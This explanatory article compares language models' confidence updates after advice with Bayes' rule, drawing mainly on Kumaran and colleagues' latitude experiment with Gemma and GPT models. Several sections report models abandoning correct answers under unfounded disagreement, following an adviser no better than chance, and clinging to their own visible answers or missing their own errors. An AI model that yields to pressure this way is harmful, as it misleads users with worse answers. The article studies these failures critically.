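# How language models weigh opposing and supporting advice, compared with Bayesian updating

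## What should agreement or disagreement do to a belief?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produces text by computing a probability for each possible next piece of a reply. Its answer to a factual question therefore comes with a degree of certainty, which later messages can change. A user may object to the answer, or another program may report the same result or a different one. Under the standard account in probability theory, Bayes' rule determines how much each of these messages should change the model's certainty.

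*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment from Google DeepMind and University College London. Models lost far more confidence after disagreement than Bayes' rule allows, while agreement changed their confidence by roughly the right amount.

One question in the experiment is whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. Suppose the model picks 25.3. A second message then gives it advice from another language model, which is correct on 70% of such questions. The advice is opposing if the adviser picked 16.8, supporting if it picked 25.3, and neutral if its answer is blanked out. The model then gives a final answer.

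### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct. The prior is the model's confidence in its first answer before it receives advice, and the posterior is its confidence in that same answer afterwards, even if it switches to the other one.

Researchers can read this number from inside the model. Just before it writes "a" or "b", the model has computed a raw score, or logit, for each letter. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores x into probabilities:

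confidence in a = exp(x_a/τ) / (exp(x_a/τ) + exp(x_b/τ))

The temperature, τ, is a constant that determines how strongly a difference in score affects the probabilities. If "b" leads by 4.57 points, its confidence is 0.99 at a temperature of 1 and 0.80 at a temperature of 3.3.

Kumaran and colleagues used a temperature of 3.3 for their main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, because that value brought its confidence closest to its actual accuracy. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 0.80 confidence are correct. To find the temperature, they ran 40,000 separate latitude questions, and the model got 75.6% of them right. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. This average, the expected calibration error, was 0.09, or nine percentage points, at the best temperature.

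A simpler method is to ask the model how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared this stated confidence with calibrated token probabilities in four models that answer without a separate reasoning stage. Kumaran scored each measure by how often it gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. Token probabilities scored between 0.62 and 0.80, and confidence stated on a scale of verbal labels scored between 0.53 and 0.65. Stated confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer. Token probabilities are the better prior for a calculation that needs the probability of being right.

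### Bayes' rule for advice

Write p for the prior and a for the adviser's accuracy. With two options, an adviser who is right with probability a names the model's answer with probability a if that answer is correct, and with probability 1 − a if it is wrong. Bayes' rule then gives

after support: pa / (pa + (1 − p)(1 − a))

after opposition: p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

If a model's prior is 0.80 and an adviser is right 70% of the time, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 0.56/0.62, or 0.903, when the adviser agrees and 0.24/0.38, or 0.632, when the adviser disagrees. An ideal observer is a calculation that applies this rule exactly to the model's own prior and the adviser's stated accuracy. Its belief rises by 10.3 percentage points after agreement and falls by 16.8 after disagreement, so the fall is 1.63 times the rise.

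The lopsidedness disappears when probabilities are converted to log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), using the natural logarithm. They are 0 when p is one half, positive above that and negative below. Under Bayes' rule, supporting advice from an adviser with accuracy a adds log(a/(1 − a)) to the prior log-odds, and opposing advice subtracts the same amount. A prior of 0.80 has log-odds of 1.386, and advice of 70% accuracy shifts them by 0.847. Support raises the total to 2.234 and opposition lowers it to 0.539, which convert back to probabilities of 0.903 and 0.632. Advice of 50% accuracy changes nothing, since log(1) is zero, and infallible advice shifts the log-odds by an infinite amount.

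Adding log-odds makes it easy to combine advice from several advisers and to measure how heavily someone weighs each one. Zhong, McKinlay and colleagues (2026), in *Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams*, had sixty people play an assistant physician who must choose between two diseases. Each participant saw a symptom and up to three earlier diagnoses from human or AI clinicians. The symptom and each diagnosis pointed to the right disease 66.7% of the time, so each was worth 0.693 in log-odds. One item for a disease and one against it cancel out. If the items for a disease outnumber those against it by two, its probability is 0.80, and if by three, 0.89.

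The researchers then estimated a multiplier for the weight participants gave each source. A multiplier of 1 matches Bayes' rule, a higher value means overweighting and a lower one means underweighting. The multiplier was 1.41 for participants' own symptom, 1.00 for human colleagues and 0.87 for AI colleagues. The same kind of multiplier can describe how a language model responds to advice.

### Why disagreement should move confidence further

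On the probability scale, the drop exceeds the rise because disagreement is the less expected event. A model that is 80% sure of its answer should expect a 70% adviser to agree with probability 0.62 (both right, 0.56, or both wrong, 0.06) and to disagree with probability 0.38. Weight each posterior by its chance of coming about:

0.62 × 0.903 + 0.38 × 0.632 = 0.80

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the chances of agreement and disagreement, equals the prior p for any prior and any accuracy a. The chance of agreement times the posterior after agreement is pa, the chance of disagreement times the posterior after disagreement is p(1 − a), and the two add up to p. If a model's confidence can be expected to fall on average after a consultation, there is already reason to lower it.

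For the average to come out right, the rarer outcome must move confidence further. The ratio of drop to rise is exactly the chance of agreement divided by the chance of disagreement, here 0.62/0.38. It grows with the prior and with the adviser's accuracy:

| Prior | Adviser's accuracy | After support | After opposition | Ideal drop ÷ ideal rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.300 | 1.00 |
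| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.857 | 0.727 | 1.27 |
| 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.903 | 0.632 | 1.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.978 | 0.891 | 2.13 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.973 | 0.308 | 2.85 |

So a larger drop in confidence after disagreement than rise after agreement doesn't prove bias, and neither does a net loss of confidence over a whole experiment. Kumaran and colleagues made up their adviser and, at each level of accuracy, asked the model every question once with supporting advice and once with opposing advice. Disagreement was therefore as common as agreement, and more common than a confident model's probabilities would imply. With a starting confidence of 0.80 and an adviser accuracy of 0.70, even an ideal observer's confidence would fall to an average of 0.767 across the two cases.

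The same caution applies outside quiz questions. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tracked models' estimates of a patient's risk as new evidence arrived. Strong signs of worsening moved the estimates 19.65 percentage points further than matched signs of improvement did. Some gap can be correct. If a patient's risk starts at 20%, a bad sign that is 70% reliable should add 16.8 points, while an equally reliable good sign should remove only 10.3. The researchers therefore divided each revision by its headroom, the distance the estimate could still move before reaching 0% or 100%, and found that signs of worsening still had a larger effect.

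### When to change the answer

Under Bayes' rule, a model should change its answer only if the opposing adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's own confidence. Disagreement lowers confidence in the first answer below one half when p(1 − a) < (1 − p)a, which simplifies to p < a. A model with 0.80 confidence should keep its answer, though with less confidence, when a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, and switch when a 90% accurate adviser disagrees.

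Gemma 3 12B changed its answer much more readily than Bayes' rule prescribes. Kumaran and colleagues hid the model's first answer from it, gave it opposing advice, and measured the initial confidence at which it changed its answer half the time. Under Bayes' rule, that confidence should be 0.50 when the adviser is 50% accurate, 0.60 at 60% and 0.70 at 70%. The measured values were 0.77, 0.92 and 0.96.

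The 50% adviser provides the clearest test. Its advice is no better than a coin toss, and the prompt described 50% as random chance, yet the model usually dropped an answer it had held with a confidence of, say, 0.70. A badly chosen temperature cannot explain this, because rescaling the logits cannot move a confidence from above 0.50 to below it. Random sampling makes the model change some answers even without advice, but it would not change an answer more than half the time if the probabilities still favoured that answer.

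### What the ideal observer takes for granted

The ideal observer starts from the model's prior, so any error in that prior carries through to the updated belief. Suppose that answers held at 0.80 are right 71% of the time, a gap the size of Gemma's average calibration error. After opposition from a 70% adviser, the correct probability is 0.51, but the ideal observer gives 0.63. A model that fell to 0.51 would seem to have overreacted by a wide margin, even though its new confidence would be correct. The average calibration error does not show whether Gemma's confidence was too high or too low at 0.80, so this example illustrates a possible error but does not justify correcting for it.

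The calculation also treats the adviser's mistakes as independent of the model's. That is a strong assumption here, because Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the adviser had been trained on the same dataset. If the model is right 80% of the time, and the adviser is right on 75% of the questions the model gets right but only 50% of those it gets wrong, the adviser is right 70% of the time overall. But its agreement partly reflects shared mistakes, so it raises confidence only from 0.80 to 0.857, while its disagreement lowers confidence to 0.667. In log-odds, the rise is 0.41 and the fall is 0.69. Shared training could therefore justify giving disagreement more weight than agreement even in log-odds, where Bayes' rule normally treats them alike. In this example, it would not justify a fall below 0.632, the confidence after disagreement if the mistakes were independent.

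### Three kinds of departure

An updater can depart from the rule by reacting too much or too little to all advice, by reacting differently according to the advice's direction, or by giving its own prior the wrong weight. A single equation holds all three:

posterior log-odds = α × prior log-odds ± β × log(a/(1 − a))

The sign is plus for support and minus for opposition, and β can differ between the two. An ideal observer has every weight equal to 1.

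Experiments on people have found each of these errors, often together. *Managing Self-Confidence* reports that people revising beliefs about their own ability updated too little overall and gave good news more weight than bad. Both biases shrank considerably in a control experiment where the participants' egos were not at stake.

The weight on the prior comes from a rule that the economist David Grether proposed in 1980. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) uses this rule to sort the participants in an experiment by how they update. Language models can be made to imitate such a rule. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), larger models shifted their inferences substantially as the researchers varied the weights in Grether's rule. Models still deviated from Bayes' rule when instructed to follow it.

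The three errors can look much alike if one measures only the response to opposition. Starting again from a prior of 0.80 and a 70% adviser:

| Updating rule | Neutral advice | After support | After opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Double weight on all advice | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.42 |
| Double weight on opposing advice only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| Half weight on the prior | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

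The updater in the last row treats support and opposition exactly alike, yet its confidence rises by only two points after support and falls by 34 after opposition. Someone who looked only at these changes would conclude that it was extremely sensitive to criticism. The column for neutral advice shows that the asymmetry comes from giving the prior too little weight, which moves confidence towards one half even without any advice.

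*Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of how people revise beliefs as clues come in, found that participants let their earlier beliefs fade towards one half and at the same time overreacted to informative clues. The study's regression includes separate terms for the direction in which a belief already leans. The paper cautions against interpreting those terms without the weight on the prior, because the predicted change in belief depends on both.

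## How was the overreaction to opposing advice measured, and how large is it?

For a preprint published in July 2025, Kumaran and colleagues asked a language model the same question twice and gave it an answer from an invented adviser in between. They ran the test mainly on Gemma 3 12B, an openly available Google model with 12 billion parameters, and then on four other models.

### The questions and the two turns

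The questions came from a public list of world cities and their latitudes. Each question paired a city's true latitude with a false one 50% higher or lower. For Ban Pa Sak, the true latitude is 16.8 and the false one is 25.3. The researchers chose this spacing so that the model would get about three quarters of the questions right. If the questions had been much easier, the model would have been nearly certain before receiving advice, and supporting advice could barely have raised its confidence.

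In the first turn, the model had to reply "My answer is:" followed by a or b. This put the whole decision into a single token, the unit of text a model produces at each step. The second turn ended in a similar fixed form, so the researchers could measure the model's confidence in both turns, using the fitted temperature of 3.3.

The second prompt repeated the question and introduced an adviser, another language model trained on exactly the same dataset. It gave the adviser's accuracy, with the explanation that 50% was random chance and that an accuracy of 70% meant a 70% chance that the answer was correct. It then gave the adviser's answer and allowed the model to change its own.

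The adviser's stated accuracy was 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 100%, and its advice was opposing, supporting or neutral. The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". These options combine into 36 conditions, and Gemma 3 12B answered each of 2,000 questions once in every condition, for 72,000 second turns.

Because the adviser was fictional, the researchers could pair any stated accuracy with any answer. Gemma was right about three quarters of the time, so an adviser that always named the option Gemma had not chosen was right only about a quarter of the time, even when the prompt described it as 90% accurate. The model could not discover this, because each question was a separate conversation. The experiment therefore measures how a model responds to a claim about accuracy, not whether listening to advisers makes its answers better or worse.

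The token probabilities were a good measure of confidence on these questions. In the calibration run, the model was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one 88% of the time. This fits Kumaran's later finding that token probabilities track correctness better than stated confidence does.

### Hiding the first answer

The models in this experiment carry nothing from one turn to the next except the text in the prompt, so the researchers could record a model's confidence, delete its answer from the conversation and ask again. A person would remember choosing the answer and saying how sure they were, and both memories could affect what they decided next. The researchers also did not have to ask the model how confident it was, because the scores were already available.

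The second prompt still indicated that "xx" replaced an earlier answer, but not which option that answer was. Gemma kept its first answer much more often when that answer was visible, so the answer-hidden conditions better isolate the effect of the advice.

When the model's first answer is hidden from it, only the researchers know whether the advice opposes or supports that answer. If the adviser names 16.8, the model receives the same prompt whether it first chose 16.8 or 25.3. The advice can still conflict with the answer the model would give if asked again, but the prompt contains no earlier answer, so the overreaction in this condition does not depend on a visible conflict between two answers.

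### How far Gemma moved

When its first answer was hidden, Gemma changed that answer in 85.0% of cases after opposing advice and almost never after supporting advice. The average rate across opposing, supporting and neutral advice was 32.5%, which implies a rate of roughly 12% for neutral advice. The changes after neutral advice came from random sampling and small differences in wording between the two prompts.

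Bayes' rule would require some of the 85.0%. An ideal observer switches whenever the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence, and some of these advisers claimed to be right 90% or 100% of the time. If a model's confidence were spread evenly between 0.50 and 1, it should switch on none of the questions for a 50% adviser, a fifth of them for a 60% adviser, and so on up to all of them for a 100% adviser, an average of half across all the advisers. Gemma did change its answer more often when the adviser claimed to be more accurate, but it started switching at far too low a stated accuracy.

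To compare its confidence with the ideal observer's, Kumaran and colleagues used an over/underconfidence score. They sorted the cases into bins by ideal confidence, took the observed confidence minus the ideal in each bin, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bins with more cases. A positive score means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts the other way round, but the paper's results follow this definition.)

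With the first answer hidden, opposing advice left Gemma 30 percentage points less confident than Bayes' rule implies. Its confidence was 5.1 points too high after supporting advice and 0.1 points too high after neutral advice.

The neutral score is a useful control because it would have been negative if repeating the question had lowered Gemma's confidence. But the score averages positive and negative errors, so it could be near zero even if confidence rose on some questions and fell on others. The 12% of answers that changed suggest that this happened to some extent.

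The overweighting ratio is the observed change in confidence divided by the ideal change. The researchers calculated it case by case and obtained 2.58 for opposing advice and 1.095 for supporting advice. If a model starts with a confidence of 0.80 and an adviser who is 70% accurate disagrees, its confidence should ideally fall by 16.8 points, to 0.63. With a ratio of 2.58, it would fall by 43 points, to 0.37, and the model would drop an answer it should have kept. If the same adviser agrees, the ideal rise is 10.3 points, and a ratio of 1.095 increases it to 11.3.

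These ratios combine results from advisers of very different accuracy. When a 100% accurate adviser disagrees, an ideal observer's confidence falls to zero. A model's confidence cannot fall further than that, so the overreaction must come from cases with less accurate advisers. A 50% accurate adviser should not change the observer's confidence, so computing a ratio would require dividing by zero. The paper reports one ratio across all accuracies without explaining how it handled the 50% cases.

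The researchers also ran a regression that estimated the average change in confidence for each kind of advice. With the first answer hidden, supporting advice raised confidence by 0.17 and opposing advice lowered it by 0.58. (The paper attaches the 0.58 to the answer-shown condition and gives 0.41 for the answer-hidden one. The two seem to have changed places, since only the reverse order fits the scores above and the 0.21 that the paper reports as the average effect of showing the answer.)

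An ideal observer with a prior of 0.80 that met all six advisers would lose 0.31 on average when they disagreed and gain 0.11 when they agreed, so Gemma's fall of 0.58 and rise of 0.17 do not prove much on their own. More notably, Gemma's loss is much larger than the ideal loss, though its gain is also somewhat too large. Dividing Gemma's average changes by the ideal averages implied by the scores, 0.28 and 0.12, gives ratios of about 2.1 for opposition and 1.4 for support. These ratios are closer together than 2.58 and 1.095, so the size of the asymmetry depends partly on how the averages are taken.

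### The adviser who knows nothing

Another measure of the overreaction is the confidence at which Gemma switched its answer half the time, which does not require dividing one change by another. Kumaran and colleagues ran 10,000 questions per condition for this analysis. They left out advisers rated 80% accurate or higher because Gemma nearly always switched when those advisers disagreed with it.

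An ideal observer is undecided when its confidence equals the adviser's accuracy, so each of Gemma's switching points equals the adviser accuracy that would justify its behaviour. Gemma responded to the 50% adviser, whose advice carries no information, as if that adviser were right 77% of the time.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point | Ideal weight of the advice (log-odds) | Weight implied by Gemma's behaviour |
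|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.21 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.41 | 2.44 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 3.18 |

At a prior of 0.96, opposition from a 70% adviser should leave a model at 0.91. Gemma was at even odds.

The first row also rules out two simple explanations: too much weight on the advice and too little on the prior. Under the equation that weights the two separately, a 50% adviser contributes nothing, whatever the weight on the advice. A lower weight on the prior would move confidence towards one half but never past it, so the switching point would stay at 0.50. Something else must be pushing Gemma towards the option the adviser names.

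The other two rows are harder to interpret. Between the 50% and 70% advisers, the weight implied by Gemma's behaviour grows by 1.97, while the ideal weight grows by 0.85. Gemma may be giving the stated accuracy more than twice the weight it should. Or it may be giving too little weight to its prior, since a model that weighted its prior at 0.43 and the stated accuracy correctly would show the same growth.

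Discounting on that scale is plausible. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how strongly models favoured different answers before any outside suggestion, and how much of that preference remained after a tool or a user proposed an answer. A Bayesian would give the initial preference a weight of 1. On arithmetic problems, the models gave it weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

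If Gemma's weight on its prior were 0.43, it would be treating the 50% adviser as about 63% accurate instead of 77%, which is less extreme but still too high. Switching points alone cannot show which account is right, because they measure only the weight on the advice relative to the weight on the prior.

Gemma's behaviour changed abruptly around each switching point. The model nearly always changed its answer just below that point and mostly kept it just above. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a confidence threshold beyond which models suddenly resist. However, much of the steepness may come from how the models pick their answers. The researchers computed confidence at a temperature of 3.3 but had the models answer at a temperature of 1, which makes the probabilities more extreme. If Gemma's confidence in its first answer fell to 0.40, it would pick the other option 79% of the time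 instead of 60%.

If a model had no threshold and always subtracted 1.21 from its log-odds, the slope of its curve at a confidence of 0.77 would be 18.6. The researchers measured slopes between 11.8 and 18.5. The abrupt change is therefore what we would expect from an oversized update with no threshold.

### The shape of the updates

Bayes' rule also determines how the size of an update should vary with the prior. Kumaran and colleagues plotted this for an adviser of 80% accuracy, for whom the ideal changes are:

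| Prior | Ideal fall after opposition | Ideal rise after support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

In each column, the change in confidence is largest at a prior near the middle of the range and shrinks toward both ends. The advice always shifts the log-odds by 1.39, which amounts to many percentage points in the middle of the probability scale but very few near the ends. Opposing advice lowers confidence most when the prior is two thirds, which falls to one third, equally far from one half. Supporting advice raises confidence most when the prior is one third. Gemma can have a prior that low because it samples its answers at random and sometimes picks the option it assigns a lower probability. The pattern disappears if the adviser is right 50% of the time, since the advice should then change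 nothing, or 100% of the time, since confidence in a contradicted answer should then fall to zero from any prior.

Gemma's updates did not follow these curves after either kind of advice, and the switching points show a large mismatch near certainty. If an ideal observer starts at 0.96 and a 70% accurate adviser disagrees, its confidence should fall by about five points. Gemma typically ended up undecided from the same prior, so its confidence must have fallen by about 46 points.

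After supporting advice, Gemma's updates were about the right size on average, with a ratio of 1.095. But their shape didn't match Bayes' rule, which suggests that they were too large at some priors and too small at others.

### Other models and other questions

The researchers repeated the latitude test on Gemma 3 27B, a larger model from the same family, and on two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The larger Gemma and GPT-4o answered 500 questions per condition and o1-preview answered 150. GPT-4o got 93% of the original questions right, so for the OpenAI models the researchers moved the decoy to within 6.25% of the true latitude. With the first answer hidden, the results were:

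| Model | Accuracy before advice | Answers changed after opposition | Ratio, opposing | Ratio, supporting | Score, opposing | Score, supporting | Score, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.6% | 85.0% | 2.58 | 1.095 | −0.300 | 0.051 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.0% | 73.8% | 3.40 | 1.26 | −0.338 | 0.027 | −0.079 |
| GPT-4o | 77.9% | 87.9% | 2.44 | 1.08 | −0.312 | −0.015 | −0.154 |
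| o1-preview | 78.2% | 81.8% | – | – | – | – | – |

OpenAI does not give outsiders o1-preview's token probabilities, so the researchers could measure how often it changed its answer but could not compare its confidence with an ideal observer's. Its change rate of 81.8% is close to the other models' rates. As with those models, some of the changes are justified, but it is impossible to tell how many without a prior for each answer.

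In the other three models, opposing advice had between 2.4 and 3.4 times the ideal effect. The larger Gemma had the highest ratio, so being larger and more accurate did not prevent overreaction within that family. It also overweighted supporting advice by about 25%, which the paper calls very marginal, although the other two models overweighted it by only 8% and 10%.

When the adviser's answer was blank (neutral advice), GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and its confidence fell by 15 points on average. That is about half of its 31-point shortfall after opposing advice, so being asked again seems to account for a large part of the effect that might otherwise be attributed to disagreement. Gemma 3 12B did not lose confidence after neutral advice, which makes it the clearest case of a response to the advice itself.

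The fifth model was a small DeepSeek chat model with 7 billion parameters. It performed near chance on the latitude questions, so the researchers instead asked it which of two five-digit numbers was divisible by 8, and it answered 74.2% correctly. It changed its answer more often after supporting advice (47.2%) than after opposing advice (33.7%), and the adviser's stated accuracy made no difference. Its confidence dropped by 20 points after support and 17 after opposition. The researchers concluded that it could not follow advice in this setting and analysed it no further, so the overreaction finding applies only to models that use advice.

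Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B on four-option factual questions from SimpleQA. The questions were hard for the model, which answered 40.5% correctly (guessing would give 25%). They gave it advice from advisers with accuracies from 25% to 100%, then fitted a series of statistical models to predict its final confidence from its initial confidence, the advice and whether it could see its first answer.

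The best of these models weighted opposing and supporting advice separately. With the first answer hidden, the weights were 3.13 for opposing advice and 1.66 for supporting advice. The same fitted model closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the pattern is not limited to questions about latitude or to choices between two options.

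This part of the study is weaker evidence of a departure from Bayes' rule because it includes no ideal observer. The weights multiply a rescaled version of the adviser's accuracy, not its log-odds, so a correct updater would not necessarily have equal weights. The winning model was also more flexible than the competing models in other ways, such as having separate weights for confidence and for changes of mind, so its better fit cannot be attributed to the distinction between opposition and support alone.

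### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated this experiment on models released in 2026. Kumaran and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the ratios of 2.4 to 3.4 they found may not hold for current systems. Several studies from 2026 test related behaviour, but none compares a model's confidence after opposing and supporting advice with the confidence calculated from Bayes' rule.

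The study with the most recent models is Tang and Lin's *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026). They gave models yes-or-no questions from medicine, science and law, each with a text excerpt meant to settle the answer. After the model answered, they told it that another assistant disagreed, in some cases describing that assistant as a specialist in the field. In the main test, the other assistant gave no argument.

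Tang and Lin calculated when changing answers in response to opposing advice would improve accuracy. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right. If it abandons a tenth of its correct answers, it loses nine and must correct nine of its ten mistakes to break even. In general, a model with accuracy a improves only if it reverses its wrong answers more than a/(1 − a) times as often as its right ones, which is nine times as often at 90% accuracy.

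Expert disagreement lowered the accuracy of all five models in the main test, by 1.9 to 16.1 percentage points. The researchers also tested four newer models (Claude-Opus-4.8, Grok-4.5, GPT-5.6-terra and Gemini-3.6-Flash) on 250 questions, with somewhat different prompts. Of these four, only Claude-Opus-4.8 reversed wrong answers often enough, relative to right ones, to avoid losing accuracy. The other commercial models in both tests reversed wrong answers only 1.1 to 2.9 times as often as right ones, when they needed to do so roughly 5 to 9 times as often.

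So at least some 2026 models still give up too many correct answers when another source disagrees. Tang and Lin counted reversals but did not compare the models' confidence with an ideal observer's, so their results don't show whether the models overreact in the Bayesian sense. A model that is only 60% sure may be right to defer to a specialist, even if the specialist turns out to be wrong.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) comes closer to the Bayesian comparison. It measured how far a hint shifts a model's log-odds towards the suggested answer on four-option questions. The prompt stated how accurate the hint's source was, and this accuracy was varied. The study used a Gemma model and one from Alibaba's Qwen family. A source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing and should cause no shift, yet both models moved towards its suggestion. They did so even when the stated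 accuracy was below 25%, where Bayes' rule implies a shift away from the suggestion. This matches the shift in Gemma 3 12B after advice from the 50% adviser.

The same models responded too little to changes in the declared accuracy. The shift should have grown by 5.89 in log-odds between 5% and 95%, but it grew by only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. In the latitude experiment, Gemma 3 12B seemed to respond too much to the step from 50% to 70%. The two experiments used different models, numbers of options and ranges of accuracy, and any of these could explain the different results. In both experiments, the models tended to follow a source whose advice carried no information.

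*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) suggests that models differ greatly in how much they respond to a source's stated accuracy. It measured how often a source with a wrong answer misled each model on multiple-choice questions. A Gemma model was misled 1.3% of the time when the prompt described the source as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when the prompt said 90%. The rate for a Claude model rose from 2.6% to 20.3%. Qwen3-32B followed the source in about a quarter of cases at either level, and a GPT model stayed below 10% throughout. The study does not treat these rates as proof of excessive trust, because a source that is 90% reliable deserves some deference, and the right amount depends on how confident the model was beforehand.

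## Why does the same model cling to an answer it can see?

Gemma 3 12B changed its answers too readily when the prompt hid them, but it usually kept them when the prompt showed them. Across all kinds of advice, it changed 32.5% of hidden answers and 13.1% of visible ones. After opposing advice, it changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones. It never changed a visible answer after supporting or neutral advice.

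The two prompts are almost identical, except that one shows the letter of the model's first answer and the other replaces it with "xx". Seeing that it has already given an answer is enough to make the model more confident in that answer, an effect Kumaran and colleagues call a choice-supportive bias.

Neutral advice isolates the bias because it adds no information about the question. After neutral advice, Gemma's confidence was almost exactly right on average when its answer was hidden, but 21 percentage points too high when the answer was shown. Its average prior therefore cannot have been above 0.79, because confidence cannot exceed 1. If that prior equalled Gemma's accuracy of about 76%, seeing the answer raised its average confidence to about 0.97. An ideal observer would need support from an adviser who is right 90% of the time to gain that much confidence.

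Very little of this rise is justified. Gemma draws its letter at random, weighted by its own probabilities. If those probabilities are 80% for b and 20% for a, learning that it drew b gives it no information about the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. The first answer would count as evidence only if the model had read the question somewhat differently the first time, but the wording barely changed. People have more justification for trusting a past choice, since it may rest on reasons they have forgotten.

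With the answer shown, Gemma's confidence ended up near the maximum after both supporting and neutral advice. It was overconfident by 9 points after supporting advice and 21 points after neutral advice, a difference that arises because the ideal confidence is higher after support. Since Gemma's confidence had almost no room to rise further, these results can't be used to test for confirmation bias, the tendency to give extra weight to evidence that agrees with one's view. With the answer hidden, Gemma overweighted supporting advice by less than 10%.

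### Copying, nearby text and ownership

Gemma might have copied its earlier letter without rereading the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which number in a pair of two-digit numbers was even, a task it always gets right. In one condition, they replaced its answer in the conversation with the wrong one. Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it must have reread the question.

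Gemma still kept about a quarter of the wrong answers, on a task it never fails by itself. Some of the advice in this experiment named the wrong number, which may partly explain this. The result rules out blind copying, but Gemma may still rely on a visible letter when it is unsure, as it often is about latitudes.

Another possibility is that text in the prompt outweighs what the model learned in training. Gemma has to recall a real city's latitude, whereas a visible answer is in the prompt. The researchers therefore invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes. Gemma got 76.0% of these questions right, about the same as for real cities. Showing its answer still reduced changes of mind from 33.2% to 17.2%.

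According to the main text, this bias did not differ significantly in size from the original one, but according to a figure caption, it was significantly lower. Either way, most of the bias remained when the facts and the answer were both in the prompt. However, the facts were harder to use than the answer, because the model had to find one city in a long list, while its answer was a single letter near the end.

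The bias disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the first answer came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. Gemma then changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones, which is not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that Gemma sticks to an answer because the answer is its own.

That is plausible, but besides changing whose answer it was, the new prompt described the source's accuracy as unknown. The original prompt did not describe Gemma's own accuracy that way. This difference alone might have led Gemma to disregard the answer.

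Gemma was also wrong to disregard the other model's answer. A model of similar size is probably right about as often as Gemma. If it is right three quarters of the time and its errors are independent, its answer is worth 1.1 in log-odds. Gemma gave this answer no detectable weight, yet it gave a weight of 1.21 to an adviser no more accurate than a coin toss. The experiment therefore compares two irrational responses, one to Gemma's own answer and one to another model's. A cleaner test would state the same accuracy for both sources and change only the source's name.

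Kumaran and colleagues compare the bias to an experiment in which people first judged which way a field of dots was moving and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the side they had already picked. One explanation is that committing to a choice saves people the effort of keeping every alternative in mind. Gemma recomputes its probabilities from the text each time, so it's hard to see what effort committing would save. Its similar behaviour may have a different cause.

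### Other evidence that ownership matters

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) varied who appeared to have made a mistake without stating it in words. Chat models receive a conversation as text with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Tsui placed the same error, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, in either the user's turn or the model's own, and recorded how often the model still reached the right final answer.

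The study defines a model's blind spot as the percentage by which its success rate at correcting errors drops when the errors are in its own turn instead of the user's. A model that corrects 60% of errors in the user's turn but only 21% in its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average across 14 open models without a separate reasoning stage was 64.5%. These models often had the knowledge to correct an error but failed to use it when the error was in their own turn.

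Tsui does not attribute this to authorship, because moving the error from the model's turn to the user's turn also makes the model start a new reply instead of continuing one. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two changes. In the latitude experiment, Gemma always started a new turn, so choice-supportive bias does not require an unfinished reply. The new turn, together with an explicit invitation to change the answer, may also explain why Gemma rejected most of the planted wrong answers about even numbers.

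The 64.5% applies to planted errors. The same formula is uninformative for mistakes that models make naturally and leave uncorrected, because the success rate in the model's own turn is zero by definition. When Tsui presented such mistakes as the user's, the models caught between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. The models therefore had the knowledge to correct at least that share, but may lack it for many of the rest.

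Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot in Tsui's tests. Yet o1-preview, a reasoning model, showed a strong choice-supportive bias on the latitude questions, changing its answer 42.6% of the time when that answer was hidden and 18.1% of the time when it was visible. A model that can correct an arithmetic slip can evidently still favour its earlier answer to a question it finds difficult.

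A model's own answer can also affect its answers to other questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) planted a yes or a no as the model's reply to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, then measured how the log-odds of "yes" changed on a different question about chess. The study covered 22 open models and 3,600 pairs of questions. The two conversations differed only in the planted word, so that word must have caused any change.

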